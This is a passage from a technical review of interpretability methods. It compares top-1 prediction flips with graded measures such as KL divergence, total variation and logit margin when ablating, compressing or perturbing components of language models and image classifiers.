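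This matters when people compare results from different reports. She compared pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. Across different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs, but the lower total variation in only 1.3%. Within one model and text, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in just 0.2% of pairs. An ablation study that ranks components on shared positions makes this second kind of comparison, provided that the components' effects resemble noise.

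### Predictions that failed

Almeida Felicio also registered her predictions and then tested her conclusions on new data. In the first test, she ran eight of the original models on a new collection of Python programs. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight, within the registered range of 0.76 to 1.29, though that range was wide enough to make the test easy to pass.

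Three predictions about KL divergence failed:

- She had expected to predict the conversion from KL divergence to flips within 15%, using how concentrated the divergence was. This failed for five of the eight models.
- A related conversion at the level of single tokens left its expected range for four models.
- The different compression methods were supposed to stay within 5.5% of a common curve. They failed to do so for every model.

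Setting half the weights to zero spread the divergence more evenly over the tokens than other methods did, so KL divergence underestimated how often it flipped predictions. The methods agreed much better when measured against total variation, with a median deviation of 2.7% instead of 7.5%. This comparison was not preregistered.

The second test used three models from outside the study and included compressed versions that people run in practice. The ratio for these versions stayed in the expected band in 37 of 38 cases. On code, however, its median fell below the registered level for two models, to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and, very slightly, to 0.987 for Granite. When she used the ratio from one text to predict flips on another, the median errors were between 9.5% and 15.6%, and exceeded her 10% limit for Mistral-Nemo. The corresponding errors for KL divergence were 34% to 53%.

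A ratio near one is therefore a good rule of thumb for compression, with errors of around 10% on unfamiliar models and texts. A ratio of 0.95 from ablating a component would be unremarkable, but a ratio of 0.1 would need an explanation.

### Which inputs flip

Averages over a text don't show which predictions change. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues examined this for ordinary writing errors. They removed apostrophes or accents from French multiple-choice questions, or replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, making a lightly and a heavily altered version of each question. One question asked for 30,000 divided by 10 and then by 10 again. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B still chose the correct answer, 300, when a few accents were missing, but switched to a wrong answer when more were removed, although the numbers and options were unchanged.

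For each of six models, Yu and colleagues sorted the questions it had originally answered correctly into quarters by clean probability margin. In all six models, correct answers turned wrong most often in the quarter with the smallest margins, under both light and heavy alterations. Heavier alterations raised the share that turned wrong in that quarter. In most models the other quarters changed much less, but the smallest model also lost a noticeable share of its correct answers in the second quarter.

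They excluded changes between wrong answers or from wrong to right, so these rates cover only some of the flips. They also found damage that the choice of answer did not reveal. Heavy alterations lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in Qwen3-32B and 1.3 points in Qwen3-14B, but average log loss, which penalises giving the correct answer a low probability, rose slightly more in Qwen3-32B.

#### Flips when nothing is supposed to change

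Even running the same model twice on the same input can flip its top prediction. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Software that serves language models processes requests in batches, and the order of additions depends on which requests share a batch. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digits can switch which one ranks first.

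Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, tested a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Restarting the software changed at least one token in 24.6% of the answers. It changed whether the answer was right or wrong, which Rane counts as a flip, for 1.38% of the questions. Sending the same questions in a different order raised the flip rate to 1.72%. Seven speed-up features that should leave the output unchanged each flipped between 1.47% and 1.78% of the answers, so none had an effect clearly different from reordering the questions.

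The clean margins predicted these flips well. Rane scored each answer by the 10th percentile of its token margins. This score had an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen flipped answer scores lower than a randomly chosen unflipped one 89% of the time. The tenth of answers with the lowest scores contained 70% of the flips.

But the length of the answer predicted flips with an AUC of 0.88. A longer answer gives the model more chances to reach a near tie and more chances for one changed token to lead the derivation to a different result. Longer answers also tended to have smaller margins, with a correlation of −0.76 between the margin and the logarithm of length, so the margin added little to a prediction based on length. Rane labels this analysis exploratory, and it cannot separate closeness to a tie from the number of opportunities to flip. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing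 scores for fixed answer options, without having the models generate an explanation.

A larger disturbance also flipped answers that were further from a tie. Storing the cache of earlier tokens in an 8-bit format flipped 3.36% of outcomes. The margin predicted flips from this format and from 8-bit weights less well (AUC 0.78), because both also changed answers with moderate margins.

In an ablation study, some flips may have nothing to do with the ablation. If removing a component flips 1.5% of graded answers in a setup like this one, the component may have had no effect. A single repeat of the clean run is an unreliable control for these background flips, because their number varies between runs. Among three restarts, one pair disagreed on 25 questions and another on 62. Rane eliminated the background flips by using a version of the software in which a request's arithmetic doesn't depend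 on its batch. All seven features then reproduced every token, while the 8-bit cache still flipped 3.91% of outcomes.

### What flips add to confidence in image classifiers

Kalita and Singh asked whether a classifier's response to small changes in an image reveals that it has misclassified the image. They rotated images by two degrees, brightened them, raised their contrast, blurred them, added noise or compressed them as JPEG files. They then calculated a consistency score, which is high when the predicted class and its confidence barely change.

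On ordinary images, the share of alterations that left the class unchanged separated correct from incorrect predictions less well than clean confidence did. For classifiers built on four standard convolutional networks, the AUCs were 0.819 and 0.876, respectively. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of unchanged classes had an AUC of 0.508, no better than chance.

To find the reason, they then sorted the images into ten groups by clean margin and tested whether, within each group, the images whose logits moved furthest were more likely to be misclassified. The average AUC over 84 runs was 0.515, which they could not distinguish from chance. In the convolutional networks, how far the logits moved was also almost unrelated to the margin. The images that flipped were mostly those with small margins, so a researcher could have identified them from the clean run alone.

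Flips may still be informative about components. Kalita and Singh were trying to predict correctness, and at a given margin the correctly and incorrectly classified images moved by similar amounts. Components may still differ greatly in how far they move the logits. In their data, flips distinguished the alterations quite clearly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, JPEG compression flipped 21.7% of predictions and brightening flipped 2.8%. Both alterations were applied to the same images, with the same clean margins, so the margins alone cannot explain the difference. The size of the change does not explain it either, because brightening changed the pixels about twice as much.

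The ranking was different on retinal scans, partly because JPEG compression barely altered them. Compression flipped only 2.3% of predictions on the scans, while added noise flipped 21.9%, compared with 6.1% for noise on CIFAR-10.

#### When clean confidence is misleading

Consistency was more useful on images that had already made the classifier overconfident. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, where average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, the consistency score's AUC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. The best single check was to blur the image slightly, which gave an AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on that noise.

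However, using this advantage required labelled examples of similar noise. Kalita and Singh trained a model on other kinds of image damage to combine consistency with confidence. When they applied it to noisy images, adding consistency improved the AUC by only 0.002.

They also tested adversarial images, which an attacker alters very slightly to make the classifier choose a wrong class with high confidence. With the smallest alterations they tried, consistency separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.83. Clean confidence had an AUC of 0.37, worse than chance, because the attacked images had the higher confidence. With the largest alterations, the AUC was 0.73 for consistency and 0.02 for clean confidence. Attackers who knew about the check could evade it by making the wrong prediction stable, but then their attacks rarely changed the prediction. At medium strength, the success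 rate fell from 98% to 6%.

Predictions on attacked images can have a large margin and still flip easily, because a mild change moves their logits unusually far. Flips of confident predictions can also be informative in an ablation experiment, because they show that the ablation moved the logits far.

### Changing the margins while the disturbance stays the same

Most of these comparisons sort existing inputs by margin, so other differences between the inputs may contribute to the result. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, instead trained a model to have fewer small margins and counted the flips again. The disturbance was the rounding error that appears when the model processes a text in a batch with 31 others.

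They first measured the disturbance on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Batching caused 62 flips over 32,640 token positions, while running each text alone a second time caused none. All 62 flips occurred where the top two logits differed by less than 0.05, which was true of only 4.3% of the positions. The flips occurred there because the margins were small, not because the rounding errors were larger. Rounding errors were about a quarter smaller where the model was most uncertain than where it was most certain.

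They also varied the size of the disturbance by changing the number format. On the same graphics processor, switching from a finer 16-bit format to a coarser one made the typical rounding error eight times as large and raised the number of flips from 45 to 320, a factor of about seven. This is close to the first-order count, which predicts that flips grow in proportion to the disturbance if the margins stay the same. A 32-bit format produced no flips.

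To change the margins, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty during training whenever the top two logits were too close. With $g$ for the gap between them and $m$ for the required gap, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\; m - g).$$

The penalty is zero once the gap reaches $m$, so it does not directly push the model to become more confident where it is already confident enough. $m$ was set to 1.5, twice the 99.9th percentile of the rounding errors. The comparison model had the same training on mathematics problems, but without the penalty.

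| | Ordinary training | With margin penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flips in about 30,000 tokens | 197 | 128 |
| Answers with at least one changed token | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct answers | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| 99.9th percentile of rounding error | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Median gap where a flip occurred | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The flips fell by 35% although the rounding errors were as large as before. This is good evidence that the number of small margins affects the flip rate directly. Anyone who used flip rates to compare how sensitive the two models' computations were to rounding would have mistaken a change in confidence for a change in sensitivity.

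The remaining flips occurred at similar gaps as before. We should expect this if training leaves fewer positions near a tie without changing the disturbance, because the disturbance determines how large a gap it can close. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty conclude that training can make flips rarer but can't lower the largest gap at which one may occur. The median is a coarse measure because logits in this format can take only certain values. The largest gap at which a flip occurred varied from 0.5 to 0.875 between training runs, but each of these values depends on a single flip.

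The experiment is also limited because training changed the model's weights and answers as well as its margins, and because the main comparison used only one small model. The benefit did not extend beyond the kind of text used in training. On programming problems, the trained model's outputs diverged slightly more often than the comparison model's.

### Deleting layers can change probabilities without flips

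Khan and Tiwari came closer to ablating chosen components. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), they compressed Laya, a model that reads a text and a question and gives a probability to each of several possible answers. Each of Laya's 28 layers adds something to the result of the layers before it, so deleting a layer amounts to zero ablation of what it adds.

Rounding Laya's weights produced a flip rate close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 0.92. Deleting layers could produce very different ratios, depending on which layers were removed. The tests used 1,494 items, and the last column is calculated from the reported figures.

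| Layers deleted | Accuracy | Total variation | Flip rate | Flips per unit of total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | – | – | – |
| Top 6 | 87.2% | 0.444 | 0.7% | 0.02 |
| Top 8 | 86.9% | 0.614 | 2.4% | 0.04 |
| Top 10 | 85.5% | 0.668 | 5.1% | 0.08 |
| Middle 4 | 60.6% | 0.473 | 38.0% | 0.80 |
| Bottom 1 | 29.9% | 0.658 | 70.3% | 1.07 |

Deleting the top six layers moved nearly half of the probability but changed only 11 answers. If the deletion had behaved like rounding, about 41% of the answers would have flipped. Deleting the middle four layers moved a similar amount of probability but caused about 50 times as many flips.

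The top layers mainly seem to affect the model's confidence. Removing the top six raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.9 to 39.2 percentage points. Since 87% of the answers were still correct, overconfidence could account for at most 13 points of the gap, so most of it must have been underconfidence. Khan and Tiwari reduced the gap to 3.6 points by dividing the logits by a suitable constant, which cannot change any top-1 prediction.

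Here the flip count better measures whether the model's performance on its task depends on these layers. Total variation would make the top six look about as important as the middle four, although deleting the top six left accuracy almost unchanged. But the top layers would be very important to someone who uses the probabilities, for instance to send uncertain cases to a person, and the flip count would not show this.

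The result also depended on the questions. Deleting the top six layers flipped 0.9% of answers on items like those in Laya's training data, and 9.1% on 800 questions from public benchmarks. Khan and Tiwari note that Laya's accuracy was close to chance on the public questions. Smaller margins probably explain some of the extra flips, but the two sets also differed in other ways.

#### What these results say about single components

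The ratio of flips to total variation is nearly constant in compressed models, but compression often acts like random noise, and an ablation may not. The ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that flips will rank components by the size of their effects, and the layer deletions are a clear counterexample.

The ratio of flips to total variation can still help as a baseline. A researcher can round all of a model's weights, measure the ratio on the chosen inputs, and compare it with the ratio after ablating a component. A much lower ratio after ablation means the ablation moved probability while mostly preserving the order of the top answers. Both measurements use the same inputs, so the comparison accounts for their clean margins, but it doesn't show what the component computes.

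Flips can also locate a sensitive part of a network when the inputs stay fixed. Khan and Tiwari found that a common 8-bit conversion, which rounds both the weights and the values passing through the model, flipped 30.1% of Laya's answers. They then repeated the conversion, leaving one part at a time in full precision. Leaving out the attention matrices made little difference, and 28.9% of answers still flipped. Leaving out the last matrix in each layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, reduced the flips to 2.9% and restored most of the lost accuracy.

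That matrix was the critical one for this conversion, but not for every disturbance. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits, one group of matrices at a time, flipped 3.7% of answers for the same feed-forward matrices and 6.8% for the matrices that prepare the inputs to attention.

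## Ablations of heads, circuits and features that report flips beside graded effects

When researchers disturb a whole model, most flips occur where the top two predictions were nearly tied. Ablating chosen components may produce a different pattern, because a component can contribute much more to some predictions than to others. Several studies have measured both changes in top-1 predictions and a graded effect for the same ablation, and their results show when the two measures disagree and sometimes why.

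### Logit differences that shrank while accuracy held

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Xu tested three language models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads by the tokens they attend to and replaced their outputs with the average over a batch of prompts, then measured top-1 accuracy and a logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

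In one task, the model completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Xu ablated five OLMoE heads that attend to the repeated name. Over 500 prompts, the correct name's average lead over the repeated name fell from 3.95 to 0.95, but top-1 accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points. In another task, the model completes the end year of a period, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is correct. In OLMo, ablating five heads that attend to the starting year reduced the average lead of valid over invalid numbers from about 5.0 by 1.98. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points, or three prompts out of 500.

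Xu concludes that top-1 accuracy is "the wrong primary metric for ablation studies in these models". These two results don't fully support that conclusion, because the logit difference is not the clean margin. Before the ablation, OLMoE ranked the correct name above the repeated name on 99.6% of prompts, but ranked it first on only 58.6%. On the other prompts, the top prediction was usually a word or punctuation mark that wasn't a name.

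The repeated name was therefore often not the strongest competitor. Suppose the correct name has a logit of 12, the word "the" has 11 and the repeated name has 8. If an ablation raises the repeated name to 10.9, the correct name's lead over it drops from 4 to 1.1, but the margin over the strongest competitor, "the", is still 1. Removing component B of the invented classifier had the same effect, because it mostly raised the score of a class that had been far behind.

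In the task with years, a prediction can flip without changing accuracy. If an ablation changes the top answer from 45 to 61, for example, both answers are correct. More than 0.6% of the predictions may therefore have flipped. Xu's two examples show that accuracy can miss a change in the logits, but they don't show that a count of flips would have missed it.

Other ablations changed accuracy a great deal. Ablating the Pythia heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy on the task with names by 82 points. On the task with years, ablating five Pythia heads lowered accuracy by 69 points, while ablating ten random sets of heads from the same layers had no effect. Xu also relies mainly on changes in top-1 accuracy to decide which heads are the main cause of each behaviour.

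The table compares some of the smaller and more surprising results. In the city task, the model reads where two people live and then has to repeat one person's city.

| Model and task | Heads ablated | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, names | 5 attending to the repeated name | +0.6 | −3.00 |
| OLMo, years | 5 attending to the starting year | −0.6 | −1.98 |
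| OLMoE, years | 5 attending to the starting year | −4.6 | −2.33 |
| OLMoE, years | 8 attending to the previous token | −6.0 | −2.21 |
| Pythia, cities | 5 attending to the cities | +37.4 | +1.04 |

For OLMoE on the task with years, ablating the previous-token heads affects accuracy more, while ablating the starting-year heads affects the logit difference more. But the two groups differ by only seven prompts in accuracy and 0.12 in logit difference, so this is weak evidence that the two measures rank them differently.

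Pythia's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 86.4%, so at least 37.4% of its predictions flipped, although the logit difference changed by only about a third as much as in the first row. Pythia had started with an average logit lead of only 0.39 for the correct city over the other one. Small leads would explain why a modest change flipped so many answers, but probably not fully, because Pythia also often answered with a word that wasn't a city.

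Elsewhere Xu recommends reporting both top-1 accuracy and the logit difference for models like OLMoE. The results support this advice better than the claim that accuracy is the wrong primary measure.

### When accuracy has little or no room to fall

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), the model's accuracy was at or near its limits before any ablation. Huang tested GPT-2 small, an older language model with 144 attention heads, on two tasks, with 200 examples of each. In the copying task, the model read four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. In the addition task, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20.

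The intact model got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the sums. No ablation can lower an accuracy of 0% (a floor effect). Accuracy near 100% can fall a long way, but it stays the same if an ablation makes the correct word less likely while leaving it ranked first.

Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases. Its average on the copying task was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a typical probability of about 44%. Huang set the output of each head to zero in turn and selected the five with the largest effects. On separate test examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which would reduce a probability of 44% to about 29%. A word with a probability of 29% can still rank first if the remaining probability is spread over many other words. The accuracies of 99.5% and 0% are for the intact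 model, so they only show how much accuracy could have changed when heads were removed.

The same ablations lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats (calculated from Huang's figures), although accuracy was already at the floor and could not fall. A graded measure can detect an effect even when the model cannot do the task, so this drop doesn't mean that the heads help the model add. The correct answer typically had a probability of only 0.06%, and almost any disturbance could change so small a number.

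Flips avoid the floor problem, because a change from one wrong sum to another still counts as a flip. But on the copying task, almost every flip would be an error, so flips and accuracy would give nearly the same result. Flip rates also cannot distinguish among components that flip no predictions, or among components that flip every prediction.

### Why a random control is needed

Removing any component may disturb a network somewhat, so a large effect is informative only when compared with the effects of removing other components. Huang selected five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Testing on separate examples matters because the highest of 144 noisy scores is likely to be high partly by luck.

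The selected heads had an effect of 0.412 nats. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads drawn from the whole model reached that, and their mean effect was 0.029 nats. Another 1,000 sets, drawn from other heads in the same layers as the selected ones, had a mean effect of 0.051 nats, and the comparison with these was just as clear.

Huang then tested whether the selected heads matter for copying in particular. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139 nats, but about 8% of the random sets had at least as large a difference. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and about 27% of random sets matched it. These heads clearly affect the output more than most heads do, but the evidence that they are specialised for copying is weak.

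The choice of random control can change whether heads appear essential to a task. Xu gave the models 118 sequences to continue, such as days of the week or consecutive numbers. Ablating five OLMo heads from the first layer lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, but ablating five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so much of the damage would have occurred whichever heads Xu removed. With Pythia, the effects of ten random sets ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1, so using a single random set could have led to very different conclusions depending on the set.

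A random control on the same inputs has the same clean margins, so small margins alone cannot explain a large gap in flip rates. But the gap doesn't measure how far ablating either group moved the logits.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, made this kind of comparison with much smaller components. Oskin trained a language model with the GPT-2 small architecture and divided it into 46,080 components, each a single feed-forward unit or attention-head channel. For each prediction, Oskin ranked the components by how much they directly added to the predicted token's logit, removed the top ones, and checked whether the prediction flipped. All the predictions had a clean confidence of at least 0.3.

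Removing the top 13 components was enough to flip the median prediction, and removing the top 128 flipped nearly all of them. Removing the same number of random components never flipped more than 5%. Flips therefore clearly separated the selected components from random ones, even though every prediction started with at least moderate confidence.

However, most components in a random set drawn from 46,080 will contribute very little to a given prediction. A ranking that beats such a set identifies components that matter, but not necessarily the ones that matter most. Comparing several plausible rankings is a harder test. Oskin did this with a graded score, the drop in the predicted token's logit divided by the average change in the other logits. With 16 components removed, the score was 5.1 for the ranking by signed contribution, 2.9 when Oskin ignored the signs, and 3.0 for a ranking by strength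 of activation.

The number of components that must be removed to flip a prediction also depends on the clean margin. Oskin found that confident predictions rely on fewer components, whereas a prediction with a larger margin would survive more removals if every component contributed equally. Component effects in this model therefore seem to vary with confidence, which would make flips a less reliable way to rank components.

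### Why the margin is better than the raw logit

Oskin argues that a graded measure should use the predicted token's logit margin over its strongest competitor rather than how far the predicted token's logit falls.

After an ablation, the predicted token's raw logit can rise even though its lead over other tokens has shrunk. This happens because a language model adds up the outputs of its components and rescales the sum to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing components often makes the sum smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left and inflates the logits.

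In Oskin's own model, the raw logit and the margin gave opposite signs for the effect in 3% of cases at the median number of removed components. In models trained by other people, they did so in up to 45% of cases.

Oskin describes the inflation as a shift common to all the logits, which cancels when you subtract one logit from another. But rescaling multiplies the logits, so it doesn't cancel completely. If logits of 12 and 10 are both multiplied by 1.1, they become 13.2 and 11. The top logit rises by 1.2 and the margin by 0.2, so in this example the margin removes most of the distortion but not all of it.

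Rescaling does not affect flips, because it preserves the order of the logits. Flips can therefore be more trustworthy than the raw logit, even though they depend on the clean margin. Oskin's other reason for choosing the margin is its direct link to the flip count.

### When the code ablates the wrong thing

If an experiment removes something other than the intended component, no output measure can correct the error. Huang found an error of this kind in an existing program for ablating attention heads.

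In GPT-2, the model places the heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by a matrix, called the output projection, that mixes them. To remove one head, a program must set that head's output to zero before the mixing. The faulty program set a block of the same size to zero after the mixing.

The order of ablation and projection matters. Suppose two heads produce 3 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Removing the first head before the projection leaves 0 and 1, which gives outputs of 1 and −1. Setting the first output to zero after the projection instead gives 0 and 2, which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

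Huang ran both versions on the copying task and compared the scores for all 144 heads. The correlation was 0.057, so the faulty version provided almost no information about the effects of the heads. The two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family, gave a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap.

Both versions change the logits and can produce plausible scores for individual heads, so a researcher looking only at the results might miss the mistake. Before each experiment, Huang's code therefore checks that only the requested head's numbers have changed at the input to the projection, and that the original output returns when the ablation ends.

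### Heads that flip uncertain tokens

*Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that flips were concentrated on tokens whose predictions were already sensitive to missing heads. The main test used Qwen3-4B, an open language model, on four sets of questions. Three sets came with a passage containing the answer. For the fourth, TriviaQA, the model had to answer from memory.

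Kim and colleagues studied one layer with 32 attention heads. They silenced each head at random with a probability of 15% and repeated this 300 times per example. They measured each token's sensitivity by mutual information, which is the average KL divergence of each run's prediction from the mean prediction over all runs. The score is high when the token's predicted probabilities vary a lot between runs.

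They used the same runs to estimate which heads were critical to each token. A head counted as more critical if the average divergence was larger when the head was silent than when it was active. They then took the 200 most sensitive and the 200 least sensitive tokens from each set and ablated each token's most critical heads. The table gives the flip rates for the most sensitive tokens.

| Heads ablated | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
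|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 14% | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 33% | 19% | 32% | 35% |
| 4 | 36% | 19% | 41% | 57% |
| 8 | 43% | 25% | 42% | 63% |
| 16 | 43% | 25% | 31% | 61% |

Among the least sensitive tokens, no more than 1% flipped in any of these tests.

The contrast is partly circular. A token enters the sensitive group because silencing heads changes its probabilities, and its critical heads are the ones that seemed to change them most, so ablating those heads should change the probabilities again. But it doesn't have to flip the prediction. When Kim and colleagues ablated only the most critical head, between 75% and 86% of the sensitive tokens kept their top prediction. The flip rates therefore add some information about the size of the effects, but the difference between the two groups is much less surprising than it looks.

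The groups also differed in confidence. On CoQA, the sensitivity score had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the entropy of the clean prediction, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Among the least sensitive tokens, the top prediction had more than 99% of the probability on average, even with heads silenced. A prediction at 99% has a margin of at least 4.6 nats, and an ablation would have to remove that whole margin to flip it. Kim and colleagues didn't sort the flips by clean margin, so we can't tell how many came from large effects and how many from near ties.

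Kim and colleagues found the highest flip rates on TriviaQA when they removed two or more heads, and they take this as evidence that the model depended most strongly on particular heads there. But the probabilities were also most spread out on that set. For the most sensitive tenth of tokens, the eight likeliest candidates held 56% of the probability on TriviaQA and between 85% and 96% on the other sets. Smaller margins between the top candidates might explain some of the extra flips. The test also had no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so it doesn't show how many flips removing other heads in the layer would have caused.

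Removing more components can reduce the flip rate. In the BabiQA column, it fell from 42% with eight heads removed to 31% with sixteen, so at least 22 of the 200 tokens flipped with eight heads removed but returned to their original prediction with sixteen removed. The additional heads may have supported the competing predictions that had overtaken the original ones. A component's effect on the flip rate thus depends on which others have already been removed.

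#### What head sensitivity adds to confidence

Kim and colleagues also have evidence that sensitivity to missing heads provides information that clean confidence does not. They divided the BabiQA answers at the median confidence and the median sensitivity, using a version of their score that discounts disagreement between words with similar meanings. Among the more confident answers, 31% of the more sensitive ones were wrong, compared with 10% of the less sensitive ones.

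They then removed the part of the score that confidence and entropy could predict. The remainder still identified wrong answers better than chance in five of the six combinations of model and question set where a passage was available. The extra information was modest, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.60, and the remainder added no information on TriviaQA.

Sensitivity can still help find confident mistakes. Rejecting the more sensitive half of the confident answers reduced the error rate from 16.0% to 5.6% on BabiQA and from 13.6% to 7.2% on CoQA. Rejecting the half with the highest entropy reduced it only to 9.2% and 10.8%. Kalita and Singh found that, for ordinary photographs, measuring the response to small image changes added almost nothing to the confidence on the unaltered image, so the kind of disturbance seems to matter. The gains on BabiQA and CoQA came from a graded score, and we don't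 know whether counting flips would have achieved them.

### Removing concepts from an image classifier

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. They built an approximation of CLIP in which each class score is a sum of contributions from 4,751 components, each a named concept such as "has feathers" or "made of metal". They then removed the concepts that contributed most to a prediction, using 5,000 images from 100 classes.

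| Top concepts removed | Mean drop in class score | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |

As the number of removed concepts rises from one to ten, the mean drop in the score becomes more than seven times as large, while the flip rate nearly triples. One likely reason is that the first removals flip the images closest to a tie, so later removals have to overcome larger margins. Confirming this would require the clean margins. The size of the drops is meaningful only within this experiment, because Ozdemir and colleagues' scores are on a different scale from ordinary logits.

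Removing ten random concepts flipped only 1.4% of the predictions. This control supports the ranking less strongly than it seems to, because an average image activates about 490 of the 4,751 concepts, so a random set of ten will usually include only about one active concept. A fairer comparison would draw the ten random concepts from those active in the same image.

These flip rates may also not hold for CLIP itself, for two reasons. First, Ozdemir and colleagues removed a concept by subtracting its contribution from the score, without running CLIP again, so later parts of the network could not respond to the removal. Second, their approximation chose the same class as CLIP on 92.9% of images, so replacing CLIP with it changed 7.1% of predictions, more than removing the most important concept did.

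### Ranking image features by flips and by margin loss

Sharma suppressed eight aircraft features, with 50 test cases for each, and no predictions flipped. Suppressing a random feature flipped none either, but it lowered the margin by only 0.001 on average, compared with 0.113 for the selected features. Flips therefore did not distinguish the selected features from random ones, which is the opposite of the pattern for Oskin's components.

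Sharma also blurred the part of each image where the feature responded most strongly, along with the area immediately around it. This did far more damage, lowering the margin by 4.91 on average and flipping 22.0% of predictions, compared with 1.11 and 4.5% for random parts of the same images. The effects were large enough to rank the eight regions by both measures.

| What the feature mainly responds to | Margin loss | Drop in the true class's probability | Flip rate |
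|---|---|---|---|
| Fairings under the wing flaps | 6.29 | 0.588 | 54% |
| Boeing 737 landing gear | 5.69 | 0.139 | 4% |
| Dash 8 landing gear | 5.40 | 0.426 | 24% |
| Business-jet windows | 5.09 | 0.321 | 16% |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 4.80 | 0.438 | 38% |
| Boeing 747 wings and engines | 4.62 | 0.300 | 22% |
| Airliner windows | 4.01 | 0.196 | 12% |
| Biplane struts | 3.37 | 0.162 | 6% |

The rank correlation between flip rate and margin loss, calculated from these figures, is 0.38. Most of the disagreement comes from the Boeing 737 landing gear, which has the second-largest margin loss and the lowest flip rate. Without it, the correlation is 0.82.

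The likely explanation is that the classifier was very confident about the images with that landing gear, all of which showed a Boeing 737. With two classes, for example, lowering the margin from 8 to 2.3 only reduces the top class's probability from nearly 1 to about 0.91. The same drop of 5.7 would have flipped every image that started with a smaller margin. Sharma doesn't give the clean margins for each feature, but the small average drop in probability fits this explanation.

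The probability drop gives almost the same ranking as the flip rate, with a correlation of 0.98. Only the business-jet windows and the Boeing 747 wings swap places. As with total variation, this agreement doesn't rule out that clean confidence influenced the ranking, because probability drops also depend on confidence.

These rankings compare image regions, each tested on a different set of images, and don't measure how important the learned features are. Blurring around the flap fairings flipped 54% of predictions, but suppressing the corresponding feature throughout the image left the average margin unchanged to three decimal places. The classifier hardly depended on this feature, even though the feature was located in a part of the image that mattered to the classification.

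The studies cited here are therefore only indirect evidence of how much clean margins distort rankings of components. A direct test would ablate many components on the same inputs, sort those inputs into bands by clean margin, and compare the rankings by flips and by margin loss within each band. Huang's experiment, which tests 144 heads on the same examples, already has most of this design. It would also need to record the top prediction and the margin for each example before and after each ablation.

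## Backup components and substitute values

Comparing ablated components on inputs with similar clean margins controls for the model's confidence before ablation, but the components' scores can still be misleading. Other components may compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair, or the value that replaces the component's output may itself disrupt the model. Both problems affect flips and graded measures.

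### Total, direct and indirect effects

In a language model, a component's output is added to the sum from which the model computes its logits, and later components also take it as input. Ablating the component can therefore change the prediction directly or through its effect on later components.

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which is the change in the output when all later components respond normally. The direct effect is the change when the researcher holds all later components at their clean outputs, so that the ablation changes only the direct path to the logits. The indirect effect is the change when the component's own contribution to the final sum stays in place but later components respond as if it had been removed. If the contributions add up, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

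A hypothetical model must choose between "Mary" and "John". A primary head contributes 2.5 to Mary's lead over John, a backup head contributes 0.2, and the rest of the model contributes −0.7. When the primary head is removed, the backup head's contribution rises to 2.0.

| Run | Primary | Backup | Rest | Mary's lead | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 2.0 | Mary |
| Primary ablated, backup held at its clean output | 0 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 | John |
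| Primary ablated, backup free to respond | 0 | 2.0 | −0.7 | 1.3 | Mary |
| Backup ablated | 2.5 | 0 | −0.7 | 1.8 | Mary |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | John |

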